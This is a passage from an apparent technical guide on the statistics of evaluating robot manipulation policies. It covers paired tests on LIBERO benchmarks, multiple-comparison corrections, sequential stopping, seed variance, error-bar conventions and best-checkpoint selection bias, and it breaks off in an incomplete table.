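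A p value above 0.05 doesn't show that two policies are equally good. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, two ways of adding geometric information to a model raised its average LIBERO score from 87.9% to 90.9% and 91.5%, with p values of 0.56 and 0.30. The gains may be noise, but the data are also compatible with a modest improvement. To claim that a change makes no difference, the evaluator needs a test that the claim could fail. *LIBERO-RIG* calls a disturbance harmless only if the whole 95% interval for the ratio of disturbed to undisturbed success rates lies above 0.95. With too few rollouts, the interval is too wide to support the claim.

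### Starting both policies from the same states

In a simulator, and with some care on a real robot, both policies can start from the same states. McNemar's test then uses only the states from which one policy succeeds and the other fails, because the rest give no information about which policy is better. Suppose the first policy alone succeeds from $n_{10}$ states and the second alone from $n_{01}$. If the policies are equally good, each of these states is equally likely to favour either one, so the p value is the probability that $n_{10} + n_{01}$ fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly.

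*Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a modified $\pi_{0.5}$ with the official one on 10,030 pairs of rollouts from LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting and layouts. Both policies succeeded in 7,986 pairs and both failed in 899. The modified policy alone succeeded in 661, and the official one alone in 484. The modified policy's success rate is only 1.8 percentage points higher, but a paired test gives a p value of about 0.0000002. An unpaired test on the same success rates would give about 0.0004, and would need about 2.2 times as many rollouts to match the paired result.

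In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), policies attempted 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks once each. Under altered cameras, one version of a new method succeeded on 71 tasks that its baseline failed, while the baseline succeeded on 9 that the new method failed. Chance cannot plausibly explain that difference. For a version built on a different model, the counts were 31 and 28, with a p value of 0.79.

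How much pairing helps depends on how far the starting state decides the outcome. If $q_A(c)$ and $q_B(c)$ are the two policies' chances of success from state $c$, the variance of the difference in one pair is

$$p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_c[q_A(c), q_B(c)]$$

An unpaired comparison lacks the covariance term. The covariance is large when some states are easy for both policies and others are hard for both, and zero when every state is equally difficult. On LIBERO-Plus, where both policies fail under many of the alterations, the two outcomes agreed in 89% of pairs, compared with 75% for independent coin flips with the same success rates. On Cowling's physical robot, by contrast, outcomes from the same placement changed on a re-test almost as often as independent flips would, so pairing on those placements would have cut the variance by only about 9%.

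Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same simulated outcome on a different computer. Jiang, Tan and colleagues ran one LIBERO policy on two machines with different processors but the same kind of graphics card, using the same checkpoint, seed and starting states. The simulator's internal state diverged on all ten tasks, and on five the difference reached the images and the policy's actions. In one task, a tiny numerical difference at the first step changed the images by step 54, the actions by step 58 and the success signal by step 88. Runs on the same machine were identical. An evaluator should therefore run both policies on the same hardware, or pairing their rollouts will help less.

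The evaluation software can also undo the pairing. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that the LIBERO test loop in version 0.5.2 of LeRobot, a widely used open-source robotics library, skips a starting state after each success. Two policies that start from the same state will therefore face different states once one succeeds and the other fails, and the better policy will skip more of them. Pairing rollouts by their position in the list would then match unrelated states. The paper also reports that the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO changes by 7 to 14 points depending on whether the robot executes 5 or 50 predicted actions before planning again. If two policies ran with different settings, no statistical test can correct the comparison.

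For paired data with several conditions, Enwerem and colleagues resample the 100 matched starting states 20,000 times and recompute the difference between the two policies each time. This bootstrap keeps each pair together and gives an interval for the difference.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A paper with 20 comparisons and no real differences has a 64% chance of at least one p value below 0.05 if the comparisons are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons $m$. Holm's method gives the same protection and can reject more hypotheses. The evaluator sorts the p values, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

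Bonferroni's and Holm's methods give different results on data from Jiang, Tan and colleagues, who tested four policies on a simulated block-stacking task. They ran 288 rollouts under the official conditions and 288 under each of three changes: a reversed instruction, blocks that start on top of other blocks, and random starting poses. Of the 12 resulting comparisons, six show drops with p values below 5% under an ordinary large-sample test of two proportions. The two weakest, both for a policy called InternVLA-M1, have p values of 0.0055, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of $0.05/12 = 0.0042$. They pass under Holm's method, where they rank fifth and sixth and the thresholds are 0.0063 and 0.0071. They are still borderline results, because the official conditions repeat the same 24 starting states 12 times and the test doesn't account for this.

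Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. Snyder and colleagues wanted to show that one version of Octo beat another on all three of their simulated tasks, so they tested each task at the 1% level and claimed 3% overall. This is stricter than necessary. The claim requires all three tests to succeed, so if it is false on even one task, the chance of wrongly accepting it is at most 1%. A correction is needed when a paper would claim an improvement after a win on any one of the tasks.

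### Stopping early without cheating

Checking the tally as real rollouts come in, and stopping once the difference seems clear, raises the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches finds a difference between identical policies about 14% of the time, and testing after every rollout is worse. Adding rollouts because the first result narrowly missed significance also raises the false-alarm rate. Snyder and colleagues confirmed in simulations that applying Barnard's test repeatedly pushes its false-alarm rate above the chosen level.

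Their own method, STEP, lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of rollouts. The evaluator first fixes a significance level $\alpha$ and a maximum number of rollouts per policy, $N_{\max}$. STEP then uses only each policy's successes so far and the number of rollouts. Before the experiment starts, a program goes through every possible tally and marks those at which the evaluator should stop and declare a winner. It spreads the permitted risk of a false alarm evenly over the experiment, so at $\alpha = 5\%$ and $N_{\max} = 50$ each step adds 0.1%. At each step it marks as many tallies as it can while keeping the risk within that allowance for any success rate the two policies might share. If the tally never reaches a marked value, the experiment ends undecided.

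The guarantee holds only if every rollout is scored as a success or failure, the rollouts are independent draws from one distribution of starting states, and the evaluator doesn't raise $N_{\max}$ after seeing the results. STEP also doesn't benefit from running both policies from the same starting states, because its tallies don't record which rollouts were paired.

Snyder and colleagues applied it to experiments they had already finished. In the towel-folding test, a checkpoint after 10,000 training steps succeeded in 56% of 50 rollouts, and the same run after 70,000 further steps succeeded in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 rollouts per policy. With $N_{\max}$ raised to 500 it would have stopped after 23, so a generous maximum costs little when the gap is large. The comparison of the two Octo versions shows how much the required number varies between tasks:

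| Simulated task | Success rates | Rollouts per policy before STEP stops |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 131 |
| Stack cubes | 0.0% and 3.0% | 225 |

STEP needed 392 rollouts in total, compared with 1,500 for the fixed design. Two established sequential methods needed 554 and 578, so STEP used 29% and 32% fewer. One of the two, SAVI, needs no maximum number of rollouts, so it is safer when the budget is open-ended, but it has less power when two policies perform similarly.

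Stopping a test early can show which policy is better, but it gives a poor estimate of how much better. After 19 rollouts, the interval for each success rate is still about 40 percentage points wide. The observed gap also tends to be too large, because a lucky streak can end the test.

### Blind trials on real robots

Statistical tests can't remove bias in how people produced the outcomes. The person running a physical robot places the objects, decides when to give up on a rollout and judges the result. If they hope the new policy will win, they can bias each of these decisions without noticing. Conditions also drift as lighting changes and grippers wear, so if one policy runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, the drift affects the measured difference between them.

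The most thorough published treatment of these problems is the TRI LBM Team's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team tested whether it helps to pretrain a Diffusion Policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from many tasks before fine-tuning it on one. In 1,800 real trials, the policies ran in random order and the operator did not know which one was in control. Each policy got 50 rollouts per task and condition on real robots, and 200 in simulation. For each success rate, the team computed a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which for 25 successes in 50 is nearly the same as the Wilson interval. In their charts, two policies share a letter if the tests found no significant difference between them.

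For tasks in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model beat the policy trained from scratch on pooled results, both in simulation and on real robots. Results on single tasks were less clear. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks and worse on one, and the tests found no significant difference on the other 12. Under altered conditions, it was better on 10 and worse on one. On real robots, it was better in 2 of 3 comparisons under normal conditions and 2 of 5 under altered ones.

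Much of that uncertainty comes from the sample size. If one policy has a 50% success rate, 200 rollouts per policy give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 percentage points, while 50 rollouts per policy give the same chance of detecting a gap of about 27 points. The 12 undecided tasks may well include real differences of 5 or 10 points.

The study also shows why blinding matters. One task, turning a mug upright, succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation, although the team had expected the reverse. Simulated rollouts had a time limit, while the operator decided when to stop the real ones. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real rollouts, their success rate fell to a similarly low level. An operator who knew which policy was running could have given one policy slightly more time.

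Careful design doesn't prevent every problem. After the evaluations, the team found an error in how they had normalised the pretraining data, which may have lowered the pretrained model's performance. In one simulated task, the fine-tuned policy scored only 33.5%, largely because the robot never moved in 89 of 200 rollouts.

Smaller laboratories can adopt most of this. Snyder and colleagues shuffled the order of their trials so that wear and drift would affect all policies alike. They also had different people record the demonstrations and run the tests where they could. Alternating between two policies also suits sequential testing, which needs the results in pairs.

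### Most reported gains on LIBERO are not provably significant

These numbers matter most on the LIBERO benchmark. According to Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 79 papers reported results on it in March 2026 alone, and many claimed a new best score. The team checked how many of those claims the published results could support, but had to do so without the outcomes of individual rollouts because most papers report only averages.

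They started from the test they would have run with full data. Suppose a suite has $T$ tasks with $S$ starting states each, and a new policy has $L$ more successes than the previous best. For task $t$, let $d_t$ be the new policy's net gain in successes and $s_t$ the number of starting states on which the two policies' outcomes differ. With $V_t = s_t - d_t^2/S$ as a measure of how unevenly the gain is spread over the task's starting states, the test statistic is

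$$Z = \frac{L}{\sqrt{(V_1 + \dots + V_T)\,S/(S-1)}}$$

and the gain is significant at the 5% level, in a one-sided test, if $Z$ exceeds 1.645. The published averages fix $L$ but not the $s_t$. So the team worked out the smallest and largest values that the denominator could take, given the averages. If even the smallest makes $Z$ too low, the gain cannot be significant. If even the largest leaves $Z$ high enough, the gain is provably significant. In between, the averages don't settle the matter.

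A LIBERO suite has 10 tasks with 50 rollouts each. Suppose the previous best policy succeeds in 475 of the 500 rollouts, or 95%. By these formulas, a gain of one or two successes can never be significant. A gain of three (0.6 points) can be, if the new policy succeeds everywhere the old one did and in three more rollouts. The averages alone guarantee significance only if the gain is at least 11 successes (2.2 points). That threshold allows for the worst case for the new policy, in which the two policies never fail from the same starting state and their outcomes differ in 39 rollouts.

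On LIBERO, 19.8% of the claimed improvements were provably significant. The share was 19.7% on SimplerEnv, a simulation of two real robot setups, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The last two shares are higher partly because those benchmarks have fewer published results, which are further apart.

The four in five LIBERO claims that did not pass the audit are not necessarily false. Some fall in the undecided range and might pass if their authors released the outcome of each rollout, which would also let anyone run the paired test. In other ways the audit is lenient. It compares each new policy with the previous best that its own authors cite, even where a higher score existed. Its test is one-sided and does not correct for the number of papers competing for the record. It also treats each score as belonging to a fixed policy, which leaves out variation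 between training runs.

A significant gain on LIBERO may still be weak evidence of skill. Jiang, Tan and colleagues trained a network of about 90 million parameters that cannot process instructions and identifies each task by number instead. It came within a point of the best published score on three of the four suites. Scores this close to 100% leave only tiny differences to measure. The team also found that $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 97.55% of 2,000 rollouts from the official starting states and 97.41% of 10,000 rollouts from redrawn ones. The 95% interval for that change ran from a drop of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.7, which is wider than many of the improvements papers report.

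## How many training seeds are needed, and what counts as a seed?

More rollouts give a better estimate of one trained policy's success rate, but retraining with the same recipe produces a different policy with a different success rate. Most papers therefore repeat the experiment with a few seeds, often three, and report a mean with a ± value. The conclusions that mean can support depend on what the researchers repeated, and they use "seed" for several different things.

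### Three kinds of seed

A seed is the starting value of a random number generator, so it can control any part of an experiment that involves chance. Besides the training and evaluation seeds introduced earlier, some seeds determine which demonstrations go into the training set.

| What the seed changes | What the spread of scores measures | What the mean estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test | Luck in the rollouts of one policy | The success rate of this checkpoint |
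| The training run | Differences between policies trained on the same demonstrations, and luck in the rollouts | The average success rate of this recipe on these demonstrations |
| The draw of demonstrations and the training run | Differences between datasets and between training runs, and luck in the rollouts | The average success rate of this recipe with this many demonstrations from this source |

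Several papers from 2026 repeat only the evaluation, not the training. *HIVE-Bench* compares 20 image encoders, training each policy once and testing it with three evaluation seeds of 50 rollouts per task. It reports a score of 32.28 ± 1.45% for the encoder DINOv2 on RoboCasa. The two extra training runs with this encoder, mentioned earlier, scored 3.2 and 4.1 points lower, more than twice the reported deviation. DINOv2 ranked third in the published run, but would have ranked seventh with the lowest score from its three training runs and the other encoders' scores unchanged.

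*DexSuite* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms and hands, tests one checkpoint from a training run on three new evaluation seeds, with 50 rollouts each. This is a sound way to measure that checkpoint. The scores vary by about 5 points across the seeds, which sampling noise alone could explain, because a success rate from 50 rollouts has a standard error of up to 7 points. The variation doesn't show how a second training run would do.

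Repeating the same test can also change the score. In *WorldToken* (2026), an imitation-learning study, 50 policies each ran the same 1,150 rollouts three times, with every seed fixed. The gap between a policy's highest and lowest success rates was typically 1.4 percentage points and reached 4.1.

Some researchers vary training and testing together. *In-Context VLA* (2026) changes the data order, the initial weights of the added layers and the starting states in the test with each seed. That suits a claim about a whole training recipe, but it can't show how much of the spread in results comes from training. The paper also reports that the spread shrinks from plain BC to the new method, and attributes this to steadier behaviour. Some shrinkage would happen anyway, because the binomial variance of a success rate measured over $n$ trials falls as the rate approaches 100%, from $0.25/n$ at 50%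 to $0.09/n$ at 90%.

The meaning of "seed" can even change within a study. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains BC-RNN on robomimic demonstrations from skilled and unskilled operators. Its training seed sets both the randomness of training and the order in which demonstrations enter the dataset. When the dataset has 12 of the 100 available demonstrations, a new seed selects mostly different ones, but when it has all 100, only the training changes. Every draw also comes from the same four operators, so the spread across seeds doesn't show how much results would vary with other operators.

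### The variance of an average over training runs

Suppose a laboratory trains a recipe $S$ times and tests each policy with $n$ rollouts. The score of one run varies for two reasons. The policies themselves differ, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their true success rates. The rollouts are also coin flips, which adds about $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the recipe's average success rate. The runs are independent, so the variance of their mean is

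$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}}{S}$$

Extra rollouts shrink only the second term in the numerator, while extra training runs shrink everything.

Suppose a recipe has a success rate of $p = 0.6$ and a seed standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8 points, and each run is tested with 50 rollouts. Differences between the trained policies add $0.08^2 = 0.0064$ to the variance of a run's measured success rate, and randomness in the rollouts adds $0.24/50 = 0.0048$. With three runs, the variance of the mean is $0.0112/3 = 0.0037$, so the standard error is 6.1 points.

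The evaluator doesn't know $\sigma$ and has to estimate it from the same three scores. To get a 95% interval, they therefore multiply the standard error by a value from Student's t distribution, which is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten, instead of the 1.96 that would apply if $\sigma$ were known. With three runs, the interval is about ±26 points.

| Training runs | Rollouts per run | Total rollouts | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% interval (points) |
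|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 6.1 | ±26 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 5.0 | ±22 |
| 3 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.6 | ±20 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 4.7 | ±13 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 4.7 | ±11 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 3.3 | ±8 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.4 | ±5 |

With three policies, quadrupling the rollouts barely narrows the interval, and even unlimited rollouts leave it at ±20 points. Spreading the original 150 rollouts over ten policies narrows it to ±11. These widths are typical values, because three policies may by chance score close together or far apart.

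Pooling the 150 rollouts and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow, because it leaves out the differences between policies. The standard error would be 4 points and the interval ±8, but in this example that interval would contain the recipe's true average only about 80% of the time, instead of 95%.

The best split between runs and rollouts depends on what each costs. If one training run costs as much as $C$ rollouts, the variance for a fixed budget is smallest at

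$$n = \sqrt{C\,\frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2}}$$

rollouts per run. With the numbers above, that is about 19 rollouts if a training run costs as much as 10 rollouts, and about 61 if it costs as much as 100. On a physical robot a person has to reset the scene after each rollout while training runs unattended, which favours more runs with fewer rollouts each. In a simulator rollouts are cheap, so more of them make sense.

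Comparing two recipes takes more runs than measuring one. With $\sigma$ at 8 points, success rates near 60% and 50 rollouts per run, three runs per recipe give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 32 points. Detecting a 20-point gap takes six runs per recipe, and a 10-point gap takes 19, or 13 with 200 rollouts per run. Guo and colleagues, with 24 runs per condition and 100 rollouts per run, detected a 5-point gap between two kinds of training set, with a 95% interval of 1 to 9 points. They compared the runs seed by seed, and their policies probably varied less than those in this example.

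### How much do training runs really differ?

Cowling's twelve repeat tests described earlier, in which 40 of 120 outcomes changed, are twelve pairs of tests on ten checkpoints, one of which was tested three times. Excluding two pairs that scored zero both times, a placement that had succeeded did so again in 39 of 56 cases, and a placement that had failed succeeded the next time in 23 of 44. Cowling calculates that two ten-rollout tests must differ by about six successes, such as 2 against 8, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

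To see whether training seeds add to this noise, Cowling divided the variance between scores from different training runs by the variance that coin flips alone would cause. A ratio of 1 means the policies' scores differ no more than they would from coin flips.

| Policy | Training runs per dataset size | Variance relative to coin flips | Probability of a spread this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
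| ACT | 4 | 1.4 | 16% |
| π0.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 25% |
| SmolVLA | 4 | 1.6 | 6% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed demonstrations | 2 | 3.0 | 2% |

ACT's four policies seemed to differ no more than repeated tests of one policy would, with the possible exception of seed 0. Policies trained with seed 0 succeeded in 19 of 50 rollouts across all dataset sizes, against 27 or 28 for each of the other seeds. In ACT the seed fixes the initial weights, so all seed-0 policies share them, and poor initial weights might explain the gap. But Cowling singled out seed 0 only after seeing the results and doesn't claim the effect is real. The π0.5 policies were also indistinguishable, with 98 successes in 150 rollouts (65%) for one seed and 32 in 50 (64%) for the other.

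The four SmolVLA policies trained on 200 demonstrations succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of ten rollouts, and they differed mainly in how often the arm started to move. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* also finds a seed effect for SmolVLA and none for ACT, but its counts match Cowling's, so they probably come from the same robot tests and are not a second confirmation. Diffusion Policy varied the most, though it had only two seeds per dataset size. Its repeat tests also varied more than coin flips would, with a ratio of 2.2, so changes in test conditions between days may explain some of the spread.

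The results for ACT and π0.5 don't rule out a seed effect. A seed standard deviation of 8 points, as in the worked example, would raise the ratio for ten-rollout tests only to about 1.27, and Cowling measured 1.4 and 1.3. Ten rollouts per policy are too few to detect an effect of that size, but it would be large enough to make a three-seed average unreliable.

Larger tests show the variation between training runs more clearly. *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark of robots that look around with a camera in the head, trained the model π0 three times and tested it with 96 rollouts per task. The average over the tasks ranged from 46.7% to 54.6% with the head camera and from 23.8% to 38.8% with a fixed camera. Three draws from a normal distribution span 1.7 standard deviations on average, so these ranges suggest standard deviations of very roughly 5 and 9 points. The head camera scored higher all three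 times, but its advantage varied, and the run in the main results table showed the smallest gap.

In other studies the seed seldom matters. *WorldToken* trained 25 configurations with two seeds each. Half of the pairs differed by less than 2% of their mean success rate, less than the typical range over three repeat tests of one policy. But one pair differed by 25%. Averages over many configurations can hide such cases, and a researcher who trains only once can't tell whether the seed had a large effect on the result.

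To estimate the seed variance, an evaluator can subtract the binomial variance $p(1-p)/n$ from the observed variance, where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ is the number of rollouts per policy. In *Reverse to Advance*, three policies for moving a cylinder had success rates of 85%, 82.5% and 92.5% in 40 rollouts each. Their standard deviation is 5.2 points, and binomial variance alone would give 5.4, so no variance is left to attribute to the seeds. With only three runs, this estimate is very rough and can't rule out a seed effect of several points.

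### Counting policies instead of rollouts

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error instead of from demonstrations, met this problem earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the results looked as if they came from two different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues showed that rankings based on a handful of runs could change after accounting for uncertainty. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, an average that is less sensitive to extreme runs.

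The most careful recent example in robotics also uses reinforcement learning, not behaviour cloning. In *Same Label, Different Interface*, Sangwan and Zhang (2026) studied how the commands a policy sends to a simulated arm affect learning. They trained ten policies for each of 15 combinations of task and command type and tested each policy in 128 simulated environments. A policy's success rate across those environments counts as one observation, so each combination has a sample size of ten, not 1,280.

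Their results show why three runs can mislead. On nut threading with the standard command type, six of the ten policies solved at least half of the environments. If three of the ten policies were picked at random, there would be a one-in-five chance that all three fell on the same side of that threshold, which would hide the split. On peg insertion, all ten policies reached the threshold when the program smoothed their commands, and four of ten did without smoothing. The medians differ by 100 points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 11 to 100. For another change on the same task, the medians were equal and the interval ran from −67 to +58 points. When a recipe produces either very good or very bad policies, even ten runs may leave the difference between two recipes very uncertain.

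*PAVE* (2026) applies the same rule to robot policies tested on LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin. It uses five training seeds per configuration and calculates the mean and spread of the five seed-level scores. In a separate experiment with three seeds and 100 trials per seed, the sample size is three. For an average over several tasks, *PAVE* averages the task scores within each seed, then takes the spread across seeds. Averaging the tasks' standard deviations would give a different answer, because a policy that does badly on one task may do well on another.

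Some published intervals deliberately exclude variation between training runs. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) averages over three training seeds, then resamples the test rollouts, and states that the interval applies only to those seeds. Such an interval can support a claim about how those three policies perform from new starting states, but not about a policy from a fourth training run.

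Bootstrapping over the seeds doesn't work with three runs. A redraw consists entirely of the lowest score 1 time in 27, or 3.7% of the time, and the same is true of the highest score. Both exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. That range contains the median of the recipe's success rates only 75% of the time. The t interval is wider because it allows for the small sample, but it assumes roughly normal scores, which fails for recipes with a split like the one on the nut task.

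Pairing can help, just as it does with starting states. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) trained a model with and without an extra pretraining stage, used the same seed and data order for both versions, and calculated the gain separately for each of three seeds. The gains varied much less than the scores. Sangwan and Zhang also reused the seed numbers 0 to 9 in every condition, but they treated the policies as independent, because the same number doesn't produce the same random events once the conditions differ. An evaluator can check whether pairing helps by comparing the standard deviation of the differences with that of the scores. A gain on all three seeds is weak evidence by itself, because a change with no effect will still look helpful on all three one time in eight.

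### What a printed ± means

Papers often print a number after the ± without saying what it is. Guo and colleagues retrained robomimic's BC-RNN three times on the can-moving demonstrations from unskilled operators. Their mean score is 85.3%, with a 95% interval from 65.3% to 105.4%. Those figures fit either 47, 42 and 39 successes out of 50 or 45, 45 and 38, and both sets have the same mean and spread. Depending on the convention, the same three runs could appear in a table in four ways:

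| What the ± shows | Printed result |
|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean | 85.3 ± 4.7 |
| Population standard deviation (divides by 3) | 85.3 ± 6.6 |
| Sample standard deviation (divides by 2) | 85.3 ± 8.1 |
| Half-width of the 95% t interval | 85.3 ± 20.1 |

The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary and stays about the same as runs are added, while the standard error measures uncertainty in the mean and shrinks. With three runs, a 95% t interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the mean. Its upper end reaches an impossible 105% here because the t interval ignores the 100% limit on success rates. For their main results, Guo and colleagues avoid this by working with the logarithm of the odds of success.

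Mandlekar and colleagues published 92.0 ± 1.6 for the same kind of policy on the same demonstrations, which is consistent with three scores of 90%, 92% and 94% and a population standard deviation. So two teams following nearly the same protocol got standard deviations of 1.6 and 6.6 points. This fourfold difference is not surprising, because a standard deviation from three values is very unreliable. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value can be anywhere from about half to six times the observed one.

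In the extreme case, Mandlekar and colleagues report 84.0 ± 0.0 for BC-RNN on Square. Three identical scores give a t interval of zero width, as if the recipe's success rate were known exactly. The tie is mostly a coincidence. Each score is the best of 40 tests, and such maxima vary less than single tests do. If all the tests were independent and equally hard, three runs would have the same best score about one time in twenty. The paper reports dozens of three-run results, so some ties are likely. The image version of the task has another, at 82.0 ± 0.0.

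With evaluation seeds, the ± can also be small because the runs replay the same task configurations. Wang and colleagues report 98.33 ± 0.09 for π0.5 on one LIBERO suite, which means 492, 492 and 491 successes in three runs of 500 rollouts. Their seeds only reset the simulator and the task order, so the configurations are the same in every run. With 500 fresh starting states, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, six times the printed figure. Wang and colleagues state that their ± describes variation between replays, not uncertainty about new configurations or training, but a reader who sees only the table could easily take it for either.

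Reporting each seed's score avoids most of these problems. *Reverse to Advance* lists the success rate of each of its three training seeds on four tasks, and the number of rollouts, so readers can calculate whichever ± value they need.

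## How much does reporting the best checkpoint raise the score?

Averaging over training seeds gives a sound estimate only if each seed's score is sound. The R3M and robomimic protocols use each seed's highest success rate from any test during training, which is usually inflated by luck. Suppose a policy stops improving early, and every later checkpoint has a true success rate of 50%. If 20 of these checkpoints are tested with 50 rollouts each, their scores will scatter around 50%, and the highest will be about 63% on average.

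### Why the best test is too high

Let $p_k$ be the true success rate of checkpoint $k$, and $\hat p_k$ its success rate in a test of $n$ rollouts. Any one $\hat p_k$ is correct on average. But the highest score in a run can never be lower than the score of the truly best checkpoint, and that checkpoint's score averages $\max_k p_k$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat p_k\right] \ge \max_k p_k$$

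The highest test score in a run equals, on average, the best checkpoint's true score only if that checkpoint always scores highest. Otherwise, it overstates on average how well even the best checkpoint performs.

The size of the bias is easiest to see when all $K$ checkpoints have the same true rate $p$ and the tests are independent. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat p_k\right] \approx p + e_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

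where $e_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 tests, 1.87 for 20, 2.16 for 40 and 2.47 for 90. For a policy that always succeeds half the time, the expected best scores are:

| Rollouts per test | Best of 5 tests | Best of 20 tests | Best of 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 79% | 83% |
| 50 | 58% | 63% | 65% |
| 200 | 54% | 57% | 58% |

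Nair and colleagues don't report the number of rollouts behind their best-of-20 scores, and the table shows why this matters. Their score on one task is 62%. With 50 rollouts per test, an unchanging policy with a true success rate of 49% would average a best-of-20 score of 62%. With 10 rollouts per test, a true rate of only 33% would give the same average.

A run of 20,000 steps has 5 tests if the policy is tested every 4,000 steps, 20 if every 1,000 and 40 if every 500. Suppose a policy's true success rate stays at 50% throughout training. With 50 rollouts per test, its expected best score is 58% after 5 tests and 65% after 40. Training for longer at the same interval also raises the score, because it adds tests. Under robomimic's rule for policies with state input, this policy would score about 65%. The re-run by Chi and colleagues had 90 tests with 22 rollouts each, and there the same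 policy could score up to about 76%. This difference may account for some of the rise in BC-RNN's scores between the two papers.

The bias shrinks to nothing as the true success rate approaches 0 or 100%, because rollout results then vary less, but it remains substantial until the rate is close to either limit. With the best of 20 tests of 50 rollouts each, the expected score is 97% for a true rate of 90%, 99.6% for 95%, and about 4% for 1%. The bias is largest in the middle of the range, so it also distorts comparisons. Policies with true rates of 50% and 95% are 45 points apart, but their expected best scores are only 36 points apart.

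Adding training seeds doesn't reduce the bias if the evaluator averages each seed's best score. Each maximum is too high by the same amount on average, so the expected mean in the example above is 63% whether there are three seeds or a hundred. The error bar still shrinks, which makes the inflated score look reliable. The best of 20 tests has a standard deviation between runs of less than 4 points, compared with 7 for a single test, and the mean of three such maxima has a standard error of about 2 points. Extra seeds do reduce the bias if the evaluator first averages the scores across seeds at each checkpoint and then takes the maximum of those averages. With three runs, that gives about 58%.

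A confidence interval around the best test doesn't help either, because its formula assumes that the test wasn't picked for its result. With 50 rollouts per test and a true success rate of 50%, the 95% Wilson interval around the best of 20 independent tests misses the true rate about 48% of the time, and around the best of 40 about 73% of the time. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a study of add-on corrections for pretrained robot policies, chose its final checkpoint from six finalists, each tested in 100 scenarios on each of four tasks. It states that its intervals account for uncertainty from the limited number of scenarios but do not correct for the selection. If the six finalists were equally good, the winner would look up to 3 points better than it is.

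### What happens when every test uses the same starting states

The formula assumes independent tests, but many simulators reuse one fixed set of starting states. If some states are easy and others hard for every checkpoint, the scores rise and fall together, and the maximum has less independent noise to pick from. If the chance of success $q(c)$ from each starting state $c$ is the same for all checkpoints, the bias becomes

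$$e_K\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c[q(c)(1-q(c))]}{n}}$$

If differences between starting states account for half of the outcome variance, the best of 20 tests averages about 59% instead of 63%. If the starting state alone decides the outcome, the bias disappears.

Real checkpoints have different weights, however, so they fail from different starting states. One checkpoint may do unusually well on the 50 test layouts but no better than its neighbours on others, and choosing the highest score then picks that checkpoint. The second test needs new starting states because rerunning the chosen checkpoint on the same layouts will not show whether its score depends on those layouts. In a deterministic simulator, the rerun will reproduce the high score exactly.

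Testing every checkpoint from the same starting states also limits how much frequent evaluation raises the best score. Neighbouring checkpoints with nearly the same weights will get nearly identical results on the same layouts, so testing the second adds little chance of a lucky score. If the layouts or policy noise are resampled for each test, even identical weights can score differently, so every extra test is another chance at a lucky score.

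### Separating luck from a better stopping point

Some of the advantage of the best checkpoint is real, because policies can get worse during training. Let $k^*$ be the checkpoint with the highest score and $K$ the final one. The gap between the best score and the final checkpoint's true success rate splits into two parts:

$$\hat p_{k^*} - p_K = (\hat p_{k^*} - p_{k^*}) + (p_{k^*} - p_K)$$

The first bracket is luck, which does not carry over when anyone else uses the policy. The second is the real gain from stopping training at a better point. An evaluator can estimate both by testing checkpoint $k^*$ and the final checkpoint on the same fresh starting states. The original best score minus the fresh score of $k^*$ estimates the luck, and the fresh score of $k^*$ minus that of the final checkpoint estimates the real gain.

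How the gap divides depends on how much the checkpoints truly differ. Suppose their true success rates vary around an average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and each test adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both are roughly normal, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose 20 checkpoints have an average success rate of 50%, and their true success rates vary by 5 points. The table compares the score the evaluator would report with the chosen policy's true success rate.

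| Rollouts per test | Best score | True rate of the chosen checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
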